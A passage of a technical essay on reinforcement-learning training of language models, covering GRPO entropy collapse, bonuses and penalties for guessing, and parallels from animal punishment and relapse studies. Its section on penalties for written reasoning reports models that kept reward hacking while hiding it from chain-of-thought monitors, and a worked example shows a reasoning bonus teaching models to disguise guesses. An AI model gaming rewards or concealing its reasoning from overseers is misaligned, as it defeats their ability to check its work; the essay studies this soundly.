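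With a bonus of 0.5, the average push is 0.154 for the guess and 0.007 for the sound attempt. By the threshold worked out earlier, the bonus would have to exceed 20 for guesses to get a negative advantage. If we follow the average updates until wrong answers have fallen from 20% to 1%, sound attempts fall from 1% to about 0.3%, although they earn the highest reward throughout. By then about 98% of groups contain no sound attempts. The average updates eventually reverse this decline, when wrong answers are rarer still, but a real training run may end first.

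The outlook for the sound method is better on problems where the guess always works. A group of eight correct guesses has equal rewards, so it changes nothing. When a group contains one sound attempt and seven guesses, GRPO's division by the standard deviation gives the sound attempt an advantage of +2.65 and each guess −0.38. Only about one group in 13 has this mix, but the sound method loses nothing in between. The sound method is most at risk while the model still has many wrong answers to eliminate, usually early in training, when entropy also falls fastest.

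A real model may also apply sound reasoning from other problems, so its chance of a sound attempt at one problem need not depend on that problem alone.

### When a penalty cancels out

Whether penalizing guesses avoids the need for a sound attempt depends on the baseline, even though the model produces plenty of guesses to penalize. The table shows what each guess gets in a group of eight correct guesses.

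| Scheme | Reward | Advantage with the group average | Advantage with a fixed baseline of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | 1 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Bonus of 0.5 for sound attempts | 1 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Penalty of 0.6 for guesses | 0.4 | 0 | −0.1 |

Under GRPO, a penalty that applies to every rollout in a group cancels out, because it lowers the group average by the same amount. With a fixed baseline, the penalty still makes the model less likely to guess, even before it has sampled anything better. With a learned critic, the penalty works only until the critic's predictions drop to match the lower score.

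The position of the baseline matters more here than the word "penalty". If the developer fixed the baseline at 1.2 and used only the bonus, an ordinary correct guess would miss the bonus and get 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, which would discourage the habit just as a penalty does.

In either case, the push doesn't favor a particular alternative, so the probability that the guess loses goes mostly to whatever else is already common. In the example with 20% wrong answers and 1% sound attempts, wrong answers get more than 95% of it and sound attempts get the rest. The model still samples sound attempts slightly more often, and a bonus can then reinforce them.

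Averaged over all possible attempts, the two baselines give the same update, as Williams proved. The fixed baseline makes a difference when a run of samples contains only guesses. Even then, it has little effect on a habit the model almost always follows, just as penalties barely change the probabilities of the tokens a model is most confident in.

Experiments suggest that pushing a model away from its own wrong answers can either help or hold training back. It seemed to help when Zhu and colleagues trained a model only on its wrong answers, but it seemed to hold training back in Xiong and colleagues' experiments when every answer in a group was wrong.

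### Keeping rare methods alive

Another approach is to keep the alternatives from becoming so rare. The most common method changes a safety limit called clipping. GRPO usually makes several updates from one batch of rollouts, and clipping stops these updates from pushing a token's probability further once it has changed by more than a set proportion, typically 20%. A token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to about 0.012 per batch. For a token at 0.9, the limit would be 1.08, which is higher than any probability can be, so the upper limit mostly restricts rare tokens.

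DAPO, the refined version of GRPO that Tang and colleagues used, raises the upper limit to 28% and keeps the lower one at 20%. A rare token that begins the sound method then needs at least 16 batches instead of 22 for its probability to rise from 1% to 50%, even if the model samples it and earns a reward in every batch. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested the limits separately on mathematics problems. Removing the upper limit raised entropy, and removing the lower one reduced it.

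Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, trained models with 8 and 32 billion parameters on competition mathematics and on AppWorld, a test of completing tasks with software tools. GRPO reduced entropy by nearly 90%. A similar method that makes only one update per batch reduced it considerably less.

They proposed two remedies, and both scored higher than the methods they modified. ADAPO adjusts DAPO's upper limit between 20% and 32%, raising it whenever entropy is below its starting level. REPO changes the advantage of each token:

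A′ = A − β × (ln p − average of ln p)

The term in brackets is negative for a rare token, so the token's advantage rises. If we treat the three attempts in the 79%, 1% and 20% mixture as single tokens and set β to 0.05, the advantage under an outcome reward rises from 0.20 to 0.40 for the sound attempt, falls from 0.20 to 0.18 for the common guess, and rises from −0.80 to −0.75 for the wrong attempt. The sound attempt gains because it is rare, so an equally rare kind of guess would gain just as much.

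Training software may have caused some of the reported entropy collapses. Petrenko and colleagues found that common training software rounds the model's outputs to 16 bits, which makes tokens hit the upper limit too early. When they fixed this and switched to a more precise number format, entropy in one DAPO run rose rapidly instead of collapsing.

The oldest remedy is to reward the model directly for entropy. Cui and colleagues found this hard to tune. A coefficient of 0.001 or less had little effect, and 0.01 made entropy explode. At 0.005 entropy was stable, but the model did no better than with other methods. Restricting updates on the tokens with the highest covariance, at most 0.2% of all tokens, worked better. The better version of this method, KL-Cov, beat GRPO by an average of 2.0 points with a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4 points with a 32-billion-parameter model. On the 2024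 AIME, the larger model's score rose from 21.8% to 36.8%.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *PAEC* that a general entropy bonus wastes exploration on formatting and connecting words. Their method finds positions where the model is uncertain and its top two candidates are close, then adds a penalty if entropy at these positions falls too low. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, choosing the most frequent of several answers gave an average accuracy of 41.6%, compared with 35.5% for GRPO. Single-attempt accuracy improved less, from 30.3% to 32.7%.

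None of this works reliably yet. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a search agent whose entropy collapsed at step 30, then exploded in later versions. Raising the upper limit alone wasn't enough.

### Seventy ways to earn food

Animals also settle on one of many equally good options. Schwartz (1980), in *Development Of Complex, Stereotyped Behavior In Pigeons*, gave 12 pigeons two keys and fed them for pecking each key exactly four times, in any order. A fifth peck on either key ended the trial without food. All 70 correct sequences earned the same reward, but each bird came to rely mainly on one sequence of its own, much as GRPO concentrates on one of several equally rewarded solutions.

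Schwartz (1982), in *Reinforcement-Induced Behavioral Stereotypy*, used a similar task in seven experiments with 115 undergraduates. The students also developed fixed sequences, except when he asked them to find the rule that decided which sequences earned a reward. Students who had first earned rewards for correct sequences were later worse at discovering rules, whether or not the new task offered rewards. Schwartz (1988), in *The Experimental Synthesis Of Behavior*, reports similar harm in tasks that differed substantially from the original.

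This would be a worrying precedent for reward-only training, but the later difficulty is not well established. Steele, Hayes and Brownstein (1990), in *Reinforcement, stereotypy, and rule discovery*, compared students rewarded for pressing a particular sequence, students rewarded regardless of what they pressed, and students with no training. All three groups solved the same number of problems in the same number of trials. The two trained groups had also become equally repetitive, so repetition may come from doing the task many times, whether or not the reward depends on what students press.

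The evidence from language models is a little clearer. Petrenko and colleagues trained one model on mathematics and then on AppWorld, and another in the opposite order. Models that had lost their entropy under GRPO learned the second task poorly, while those trained with DAPO or REPO kept learning. But the models differed in training method as well as entropy, so something else about GRPO may have contributed.

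### Can reward produce variety?

If reward makes behaviour repetitive, a developer might reward variety instead. *Failure To Produce Response Variability With Reinforcement* (Schwartz, 1982) reports a test of this idea with pigeons, which received food only if a correct sequence differed from the one before. No bird produced more than a few sequences or earned more than half of the available food.

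Page and Neuringer showed in 1985 that the fifth-peck rule was to blame. Of the 256 possible sequences of eight pecks, only 70 have four on each key, so a bird that pecked at random would lose about 73% of its trials. When Page and Neuringer dropped this rule and required only that each sequence differ from the last, pigeons earned food on more than 90% of trials. In a control condition, the birds got food in the same pattern whether they varied or not, and they varied less, so missing some rewards could not alone explain the variety.

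Nergaard and Holth (2020) report in *A Critical Review of the Support for Variability as an Operant Dimension* that later experiments have reliably repeated the basic result, but they doubt that the animals learn to vary as such. A sequence that has just earned food can't earn it again for a while, so it weakens, while neglected sequences are more likely to earn food and grow stronger. This cycle of reward and extinction could by itself keep behaviour varied. They point out, for example, that in one experiment forcing a pause between pecks raised the share of successful sequences from under 32% to about 75%, although delays normally make learning harder.

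The weaker explanation is enough for training a model. REPO's formula similarly lowers the advantage of common tokens and raises that of rare ones, and it doesn't require the model to learn a general tendency to vary.

When Schwartz made the undergraduates' reward depend on varying the sequence, they found patterns that met the requirement with the least possible variation. A model given a bonus for different solutions could likewise earn it by rewording the same guess.

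### When the reward stops

When a behaviour stops being rewarded, which psychologists call extinction, animals usually start to behave more variably. This gives them a way out of a fixed habit that GRPO lacks. Stahlman, Roberts and Blaisdell (2010) call this increase the best-established generalization about variation, citing experiments with pigeons, rats and people, but they warn that training and extinction differ in too many ways for the increase to be easily explained.

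Benavides, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Renewal of spatial response distributions in rats*, measured the change with the same entropy formula, using base-2 logarithms. Six rats each had five levers, and only the middle one earned condensed milk. Entropy rose in every rat, from between 0.1 and 1.3 bits while the reward continued to between 1.1 and 2 bits after it stopped, out of a possible 2.3. But the researchers moved the rats to a chamber with different lights, patterns and smells when they stopped the reward, so extinction may not explain the whole increase. The rats also pressed much less, and most pressed the middle lever less than once every two minutes.

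A model trained with GRPO doesn't start trying other things when its habit stops earning reward, because a group of answers that all earn 0 leaves its entropy as low as before. A fixed baseline above zero would match the animals' behavior better, because it would give those answers a negative advantage, and a negative advantage on a likely output raises entropy.

*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) reports a severe case of this in a 7-billion-parameter model trained with Clip-Cov, another method from Cui and colleagues. Within 400 steps, the model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell to 0.2%, and its solutions ran to the length limit without giving an answer in the required form. Nearly every attempt then failed, so most updates had no differences in reward to learn from, and the model didn't recover.

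### What entropy leaves out

Entropy doesn't distinguish sound reasoning from unsound. A model that guesses correctly on 79% of its attempts, reasons soundly on 1% and gets the other 20% wrong has an entropy of 0.55. Swapping the first two figures doesn't change the entropy. Token entropy is even less informative, because it also counts different ways to phrase the same solution.

Yu and colleagues separated some of these sources. They used six methods to train models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and the methods with more entropy weren't consistently more accurate. One method drove entropy close to zero early on and still solved 61.0% and 71.0% of a set of mathematics problems, compared with 63.8% and 71.8% for GRPO. In all 12 cases they compared, failed attempts had higher token entropy than successful ones, so a method that preserves entropy may mostly preserve uncertainty about wrong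 solutions.

They also sorted the correct solutions by strategy, counting only those with valid reasoning, and calculated the effective number of strategies. This number fell under every method they could assess, to between 84% and 99.9% of its original value. Models that kept more strategies tended to solve more problems within 64 attempts. However, that finding comes from at most six trained models of each size, each trained once, and depends on another model's judgment of whether the reasoning was valid.

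Cui, Petrenko, Yang and their colleagues judge their remedies by final answers, so their improvements don't show whether guessing became less common. A developer can directly make sound attempts more likely by first fine-tuning the model on worked solutions. If this raised the probability of a sound attempt from 1% to 10%, the share of groups of eight attempts with no sound one would fall from 92% to 43%.

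## What penalties add and what they cost

A correct answer reached by guessing still earns the outcome reward, so guessing is still reinforced. A developer whose grader can recognise guesses could keep that reward but subtract a penalty from it. In animals and people, punishment can suppress a behaviour that is still rewarded. It can also work in a language model, as the penalty on flawed positives did, but it also changes how often the model writes things that the grader didn't penalise.

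### Punishing a behaviour that still pays

In *Punishment insensitivity in humans is due to failures in instrumental contingency learning*, 135 people clicked on two planets to earn points. Then one planet became dangerous, and each click on it had a 20% chance of bringing a spaceship that took a fifth of the player's points. Players could sometimes block the attack by spending 50 points on a shield. The other planet sometimes brought a harmless ship. Both planets still earned players as many points as before, so a click on the dangerous one was much like a correct guess with a deduction. By the second of three rounds, players clearly preferred the safe planet, and the preference was stronger in the third.

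Some players never changed, which the researchers attribute mainly to a failure to learn which planet brought the attacks. *Punishment insensitivity emerges from impaired contingency detection* (Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel, Ma and colleagues, 2019) reached the same conclusion about rats that kept pressing a punished lever. It found that these rats didn't dislike the punishment any less than other rats, or want the reward any more. But ignorance doesn't explain every case, because in *A cognitive pathway to punishment insensitivity*, a follow-up with 167 players, some carried on even after the researchers told them which planet to avoid.

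The training algorithm applies each penalty to the rollout that received it, so there is no ambiguity about which rollout is being penalized. But GRPO spreads the deduction over every token in that rollout, including any sound algebra before the guess, so the penalty doesn't single out the guess.

Punishment also works better when there is another way to earn a reward. *Differential vulnerability to the punishment of cocaine related behaviours* describes rats that were sometimes punished for seeking cocaine. They held back more readily if they could also earn sugar by poking their noses into a different device. This is an argument for combining a penalty on guessing with a bonus for sound reasoning.

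### Strength, timing and consistency

The classic account of what makes punishment effective, a 1966 review by Azrin and Holz, emphasizes how intense, immediate and consistent the punishment is.

Solomon (1964) writes that experimenters can produce anything from a brief dip with full recovery to complete suppression of a previously rewarded behaviour just by varying the intensity of the punishment. Very mild punishment can even serve as a cue or a reward. A penalty in GRPO never becomes a reward, but a weak one can fail to discourage the behaviour. In the original cubic example, training still reinforces guesses under any penalty below 0.6.

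*Increasing the suppressive effect of delayed punishers*, a review, reports that delay can weaken punishment, but the follow-up to the planet game varied the delay between the click and the ship and found no significant effect. Delay itself makes no difference for a model, because the training algorithm has a record of every token and can apply a penalty to the first one as easily as to the last.

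Consistent punishment mattered a lot in the treatment of five people who injured themselves. A time-out or a brief physical restraint after every instance greatly reduced the self-injury. When therapists punished it at most once every two or five minutes, it returned to roughly its original level in four of the five people. In two of those four, it stayed low when the therapists moved to the less frequent punishment gradually.

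An inconsistent grader is less of a problem for a model. On average, a penalty of 1 applied to a random half of guesses has the same effect as a penalty of 0.5 applied to every guess, so the developer can make up for random misses with a larger deduction. A larger deduction doesn't help if the grader always misses the same kind of guess, because that kind then scores higher than the guesses the grader catches and may replace them.

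Animals and models also respond differently when every option carries a penalty. In an experiment where animals could make two responses that earned rewards at different rates, punishing both responses reduced them by the same percentage, until the animals had almost stopped responding. A model can't stop responding, and under GRPO equal penalties cancel out.

Punishment is often thought to work only while it lasts. *Aversive control versus stimulus control by punishment* traces this belief partly to an experiment that Estes published in 1944. Adding electric shocks to extinction made the behaviour decline faster, but the behaviour increased again once the shocks stopped. Azrin and Holz suggested instead that the shock had merely become a signal that no reward was available. Epstein (1985), in *Positive Side Effects of Reinforcement*, adds that the effect of a single reward is temporary too,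 and that severe or prolonged punishment can have lasting effects.

### Do the side effects hold up?

The psychologist Murray Sidman argued against punishment in his book *Coercion and Its Fallout*, partly because of its side effects. *A Discussion of Positive Behavior Support and Applied Behavior Analysis* lists the usual side effects as escape and avoidance, aggression, stress and anxiety. It also cites Lerman and Vorndran on how punishment that works rewards the person who punishes. For example, if a child stops making noise when a parent shouts, the silence rewards the parent for shouting.

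*Punishment and its putative fallout* (Fontes and Shahan, 2021) reexamines Sidman's concerns about the side effects of punishment and finds that they lack strong empirical support. This doesn't show that punishment is harmless, but a developer shouldn't assume that penalties will have bad effects on a model just because they are said to have them on animals.

Two of the alleged effects have plausible counterparts in training. A model can avoid a penalty by avoiding detection, and a developer who penalizes visible cheating will see less of it, which may encourage more penalties whether or not the cheating has stopped. The better-documented side effects in language models come from the arithmetic of the update and have nothing to do with fear or anger.

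### Where the lost probability goes

As in negative-only training, a penalty on one option raises the logits of the others in proportion to their current probabilities. *Distillation as Probability Transport* (2026) derives this for a single token. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) proves that the most likely alternative therefore gets the largest increase, whether or not it is good.

The table applies this to the attempts at the cubic problem. Each row shows one exaggerated step, with an advantage of −1 and a learning rate of 1. The percentages are for guessed, sound and wrong attempts, in that order.

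| Before | Penalized attempt | After |
|---|---|---|
| 50, 20, 30 | Guess | 31.8, 25.6, 42.5 |
| 60, 35, 5 | Guess | 42.3, 52.2, 5.5 |
| 60, 35, 5 | Wrong | 67.9, 30.9, 1.2 |

In the first row, the penalty makes guessing much rarer, but wrong attempts gain more than sound ones because they were already more common. The share of right answers falls from 70% to about 57%. In a real run, the outcome reward would also make wrong attempts less common, so accuracy needn't fall. Still, this is a good reason to delay a penalty on guessing until sound attempts outnumber wrong ones, as Ding and colleagues do. In the second row, sound attempts are the more common kind, so they gain most of the probability that guessing loses.

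In the third row, sound attempts become rarer even though the penalty applies only to the wrong attempt. The sound attempt's logit rises, but the guess's logit rises more, so the guess takes probability from both the sound and wrong attempts. Ren and Sutherland named this the squeezing effect and studied it in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports that the effect appears even in a simple classifier with no language involved, when training penalizes an option that was already unlikely.

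Researchers describe the consequences for rare methods in opposite ways. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) warns that penalties feed the dominant path and starve rarer valid ones. The analysis in *F-GRPO* finds that the probability wrong answers lose goes to everything else, including correct answers the model didn't happen to sample. Both can be right. After a small step, an unpenalized option gains probability only if its own probability is larger than

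S − p

where S is the sum of the squares of all the probabilities and p is the penalized option's probability. In the third row this is 0.485 − 0.05 = 0.435, and the sound attempt has only 0.35. In the first two rows it is negative, so both alternatives gain.

S is an average of the probabilities, so it can't be larger than the largest of them. Penalizing the most common option therefore always raises the probability of every other option, even if only slightly. The squeezing happens when rare mistakes are penalized but a dominant habit isn't. An outcome reward does this to a model that mostly guesses correctly, while a penalty on the guessing itself counteracts the squeezing.

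None of this makes rewards safer than penalties. Rewarding right answers and penalizing wrong ones give the same update when averaged over samples, so rewards would lower the probability of the sound attempt in the third row just as much. A penalty for drifting away from the original model does limit this effect. According to the calculations in *Rate or Fate?* (2026), it pulls the proportions among the good responses, and among the bad ones, back towards their starting values. If the model started out guessing, this penalty helps preserve that habit too.

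### Penalizing text that correct answers share

The table lists the attempts as separate options, but a wrong solution can be nearly the same text as a right one. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured how penalizing wrong solutions affects the right ones. They sampled eight responses to each mathematics question from three small models and kept the questions with both right and wrong answers. For each question, they made a single GRPO update to the original model and measured how much more likely the correct responses had become. They then repeated this with every negative advantage set to zero.

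For many questions, the full update hardly raised the probability of the correct responses. In a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters, it lowered that probability for a significant share of questions. Deng and colleagues call this effect lazy likelihood displacement. Without the penalties, the probability often rose several times as much. In a Qwen model, however, it rose more with the penalties than without them for some questions.

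Wrong responses to the affected questions tended to be almost right. One question was how many primes below 30 are odd. A wrong response listed all ten primes correctly but stopped its list of odd numbers at 27, so it missed 29 and answered 8 instead of 9. GRPO penalizes every token in this response, although nearly all of its content also belongs in a correct solution. In Deng and colleagues' theory, the penalty does more damage when the network represents the correct and wrong responses similarly. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) extends the analysis to models that use search tools, and adds that penalties do more harm when the model had assigned the wrong response a low probability.

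When a guess at the cubic gets a negative advantage, training can also discourage the algebra that the guess shares with a sound attempt. This risk is the same whether the negative advantage comes from a penalty or a missed bonus.

Dropping the penalties doesn't seem to be the best option. When Deng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B in full, it averaged 41.1% over five sets of problems with GRPO and 39.8% without the negative advantages. A single problem on the 2024 AIME accounts for about half of that gap, so this is weak evidence. Their own method keeps the penalties but weakens them on the tokens where they do the most damage to correct responses. These are often words from valid steps, such as "odd" and "intersection" in the question about primes. With this method, the model averaged 41.9%.

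The method had a higher average than GRPO in all five of their comparisons, by between 0.8 and 2.4 points. The largest gain is less convincing because most of it came from a set of 40 competition problems, where a 3-billion-parameter model solved five more than before. The model's scores on two of the other sets went down. Still, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) also favours adjusting penalties token by token over discarding them. The methods that spare the steps before the first mistake do something similar, but they need a judge to find the mistake.

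### Penalties on written reasoning

Some penalties target what a model writes about its own behaviour. For example, a developer might penalize a programming model for writing that it plans to make the tests pass without solving the problem. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that penalizing the stated intent to cheat could remove the statement without stopping the cheating.

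Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking (earning the reward without properly doing the task) accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. Over the course of training, terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of reward hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

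If those signs track the number of shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent shortcuts rose from about 11 to 46, while those the model mentioned fell by about a tenth, from about 89 to 80. Someone who read the reasoning could therefore still see most of the shortcuts. The much larger drop in vocabulary suggests that the model also talked about shortcuts less in each solution, or less often in solutions that didn't contain any.

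In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the grader, talk of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop. The comparison is weaker evidence about the shortcuts themselves, which may have increased for other reasons. Dragan and Popa give the run as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

A policy alone isn't enough to avoid this. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* discusses an error that exposed the reasoning to the reward in about 8% of the training episodes of Claude Mythos Preview. The same error had affected two earlier models, and Anthropic took a long time to notice it. Redwood Research thinks that reading 100 random examples of the grader's exact input would probably have caught it. A developer can also check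 for this automatically by changing the reasoning, leaving the rest of the rollout alone, and seeing whether the reward changes.

Nobody has shown that these errors made the models less candid, and Redwood Research suspects that they weren't the main influence. It guesses that the models don't clearly separate their private reasoning from their output, and sometimes think in the output. Training that rewards good-looking output would then also shape the private reasoning, even if no grader reads that reasoning.

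### Does a bonus for good reasoning avoid this?

A reward-only scheme never subtracts anything for an admission, but an admission can still forfeit a bonus given for reasoning that looks sound. In the guessed attempt at the cubic, the model writes that 5 doesn't satisfy its equation and gives 5 as its answer anyway. Suppose half of the guesses include an admission like this and the other half are smooth enough to fool the grader, which gives a bonus of 0.5 for reasoning without a visible flaw.

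| Attempt | Probability | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess that admits the contradiction | 0.25 | 1 | +0.075 |
| Smooth guess | 0.25 | 1.5 | +0.575 |
| Sound | 0.20 | 1.5 | +0.575 |
| Wrong | 0.30 | 0 | −0.925 |

The smooth guess has the same advantage as the sound attempt and is more common, so it grows faster. The candid guess falls behind and will get a negative advantage once wrong attempts become a little rarer. The scheme would teach the model to hide its guesses even though no score is below zero. Giving a bonus for the admission instead would be little better, because it would increase the reward for guessing.

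Any score that depends on the text therefore puts pressure on the model to make its reasoning look good, whether or not the score includes penalties. The harm depends on how easily the model can make its reasoning look better than it is. Mathematics is a fairly favourable case. If the grader requires every step of a derivation and checks each one properly, the model can pass only by writing a valid derivation, so it matters less whether it guessed the answer first. It is much harder to check whether a model has honestly explained why it approved a loan or chose a shortcut, because a false explanation can be perfectly coherent.

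### When the grader is wrong

Graders also mark some valid reasoning as flawed. In the usual group of ten attempts at the cubic, with five guesses, two sound attempts and three wrong ones, suppose the grader mistakes one of the sound attempts for a guess. With a bonus of 0.5, the misjudged attempt earns 1 and the group's average is 0.75, so its advantage is +0.25. Training still makes the attempt more likely, but by less than it should. If the developer instead removes the whole reward for flawed reasoning, as Lu and colleagues did, the misjudged attempt earns 0 and the average is 0.1, so training makes the attempt less likely.

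The missed bonus does less harm here because it is smaller, and the equivalent penalty of one third would do no more harm. But only a penalty can push a misjudged right answer down to the level of a wrong one. The mistake can also affect other answers. A misjudged sound attempt closely resembles other sound attempts, so a negative advantage for it is the kind that lowers the probability of correct answers. In one example from Deng and colleagues, a response with the right answer in the wrong format received no reward, and the correct responses to that question were among those whose probability rose least.

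How much a grader's mistakes weaken the incentive is easy to calculate. If the grader flags a share d of the guesses and a share f of the sound attempts, the average gap in reward between sound reasoning and a correct guess is

(d − f) × the size of the bonus or penalty

The judge that Mang and colleagues used flagged 97% of flawed solutions and 17% of sound ones, so a bonus of 0.5 with that judge would have the same average effect as a bonus of 0.4 with a judge that made no errors. If a grader flagged sound attempts as often as guesses, the bonus would have no effect on average. If it preferred smooth guesses to clumsy but valid algebra, the bonus would favor guessing.

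Penalties and missed bonuses differ more when the developer adds up scores for individual steps, because deductions already favour shorter solutions. Suppose the grader misjudges 5% of valid steps. A sound attempt with 12 steps has a 46% chance of at least one false deduction. If each deduction is 1 point, it loses 0.6 points on average, while an answer with no reasoning loses nothing. If the grader instead gives 1 point for each valid step and misses 5% of them, the sound attempt earns 11.4 points on average instead of 12, so writing out the steps still raises the score.

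A developer can reduce false penalties by asking for several judgements and deducting points only if all of them are negative. With three independent judgements as accurate as those of Mang and colleagues' judge, the share of sound attempts penalized would fall from 17% to about 0.5%, while the share of guesses penalized would fall only from 97% to 91%. In practice the same judge tends to repeat its mistakes, so the improvement would be smaller, and a valid but unusual method that it always rejects would still be penalized every time.

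## Whether a habit is removed or only suppressed

A bonus or a penalty may make guessing rare by the end of training without removing whatever produced it. Animals and people often return to a behaviour that seemed to have disappeared. A language model might likewise go back to guessing when users write prompts unlike those in training, or when another developer trains it further.

### How extinguished behaviour returns

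Psychologists classify these returns by what triggers them. Spontaneous recovery is a return after time has passed, renewal is a return in a different setting, and resurgence is a return when the behaviour that replaced the old one is rewarded less or not at all.

Bernal-Gamboa, Gámez and Podlesnik (2026), in *Additivity of resurgence and spontaneous recovery*, describe an example of spontaneous recovery. Students clicked more than 100 times a minute to destroy enemy vehicles in a computer game, and fewer than 20 times a minute once clicking had stopped working. Two days later they clicked more than 40 times a minute, although clicking still didn't work. In an example of resurgence, adults earned money by pressing a button on a screen. They stopped pressing it when only a second button paid, but returned to it, at about 40 presses a minute, when the second button stopped paying too.

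In renewal experiments, researchers usually train an animal in one place, extinguish the behaviour in another and then return the animal to the first. When Benavides and colleagues did this with rats and five levers, the rats briefly went back to both their old rate of pressing and their old preference for the middle lever.

Bouton (2002), in *Context, Ambiguity, and Unlearning*, concludes that an animal keeps its original learning after extinction and learns something new alongside it, so its behaviour depends on the context. On this view, the passage of time and the loss of a newer reward are also changes of context, and two changes together should bring back more of the extinguished behaviour than either alone.

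Bernal-Gamboa and colleagues tested this on 80 students, who defended the coast of Andalusia from planes in a video game. At first, clicking the only key destroyed the planes. Then a second key appeared, and only that one worked. Half of the students took the final test immediately, and the other half took it two days later. Within each half, the second key kept working for some students and stopped working for the others.

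Students who faced neither change hardly returned to the first key. Either change alone brought back some clicking, and both together brought back significantly more, at 19.7 clicks a minute. The rates after the separate changes added up to 21.6, which isn't significantly different, so Bernal-Gamboa and colleagues call the effects additive. That description is a little too precise for the evidence, because adding the two rates double-counts any clicks that students would have made anyway, and the test lasted only 16 seconds per student.

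### Resurgence in treatment

In functional communication training, problem behaviour can return when therapists start to reward requests less often, which is an example of resurgence. Briggs and colleagues saw this in 19 of 25 cases, and at 47 of the 111 steps by which therapists reduced the rewards.

Their definition of resurgence was generous. They counted a step if the rate of problem behaviour in any of the next three sessions was higher than in all of the previous five. If the rate only fluctuated at random, the highest of the eight sessions would be one of the last three in 3/8 of cases, or about 42 of the 111 steps. (Ties between sessions with no problem behaviour would lower this number.)

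The size of the increases is better evidence. At the steps with resurgence, the highest rate rose from an average of 13% of the original level to 66%. In six of the 19 cases, it reached or exceeded its average level when the behaviour still earned a reward.

The increases were temporary in every case, and *The Need to Distinguish between "Lapse" and "Relapse"* describes this as typical while an effective treatment continues. But trained therapists ran these sessions, and Briggs and colleagues warn that parents may be more likely to give in when the behaviour returns, which would probably sustain it.

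*Relative effects of four resurgence‐mitigation strategies informed by behavioral momentum theory* (Mitteer, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed data from children treated in this way. Resurgence fell most when the problem behaviour had earned rewards less often before treatment, either alone or combined with a longer treatment and less frequent rewards for requests. A longer treatment alone helped less. Each comparison included only three to six children, but the results suggest that preventing a habit from becoming strong reduces resurgence more than treating it for longer.

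### Does punishment last longer than extinction?

Punishment doesn't seem to prevent renewal either. In experiments that Marchant and colleagues review, rats learn to press a lever for a drug in one chamber, then go through extinction or punishment in another. After either procedure, they start pressing again when they return to the first chamber, even though pressing no longer delivers the drug.

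The relapses look alike even though only the punished rats have learned that pressing brings a shock. Shocks that came whatever the rats did had no effect on how much drug they took, so the punished rats aren't simply afraid of the second chamber.

Similar relapses after extinction and punishment can also depend on the same brain region in opposite ways. Temporarily inactivating the basolateral amygdala, a region involved in emotional learning, reduced relapse to cocaine seeking in rats that had undergone extinction but increased it in rats that had been punished.

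For a model trained with GRPO, it mostly doesn't matter whether training rewards sound reasoning or penalizes guessing. A bonus and the equivalent penalty produce the same updates, and therefore the same weights, so there is no reason to expect the effect of one to last longer than that of the other.

Another kind of relapse, reacquisition, is probably more relevant to guessing. *Renewal and reacquisition of substance-associated relapse* (Rodríguez-Lausell, Goold and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for the rapid return of drug-taking once the old response brings the drug again. In one experiment with alcohol, rats that had been through extinction responded less at first, but about as much overall as rats that hadn't. A cue that reminded rats of extinction reduced renewal but didn't prevent reacquisition. Correct guesses always earn the outcome reward, so a model that starts guessing again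 is rewarded as soon as a guess is right.

### What fine-tuning leaves in place

Early evidence that fine-tuning can hide an ability without deleting it comes from small models. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), Jain, Kirk and colleagues trained a model to count letters, mostly a, and then fine-tuned it to count b. In some of the fine-tuning data, b appeared exactly once more than a, so the model could get the right answer by counting a and adding one.

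Fine-tuning seems to have added a small change on top of the model's old ability to count the letter a. Jain and colleagues call this kind of change a wrapper. After fine-tuning with a small learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count a and made the model worse at counting b.

They also taught models that write children's stories to stop including plot twists. The most effective method reduced twists to 12% of stories, the same share as a model that had never seen twists in training. Then they trained both models to write twists. After 30 steps, the model that had been taught to stop included twists in 56% of its stories, and the model that had never seen them did so in 31%. After 3,000 steps, the shares were 75% and 81%.

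The two models behaved alike before this retraining, but one apparently still had much of the old ability. But nearly all of the reported percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, so each probably comes from only 16 stories, which would make the gap after 30 steps four stories. The training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the text, is more convincing evidence. In the models that had once written twists, it fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the comparison models never reached.

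Jain and colleagues fine-tuned their models on fixed examples. Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own outputs and tends to change the model less. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools, either with reinforcement learning (GRPO) or by having it imitate given answers. When the two methods did equally well on the new task, the GRPO model kept almost all of its performance on unrelated tests, while the model trained by imitation often lost a lot.

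They explain this with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. If p₀ is an output's probability before training and p its probability afterwards, one version is

D = Σ p ln(p / p₀)

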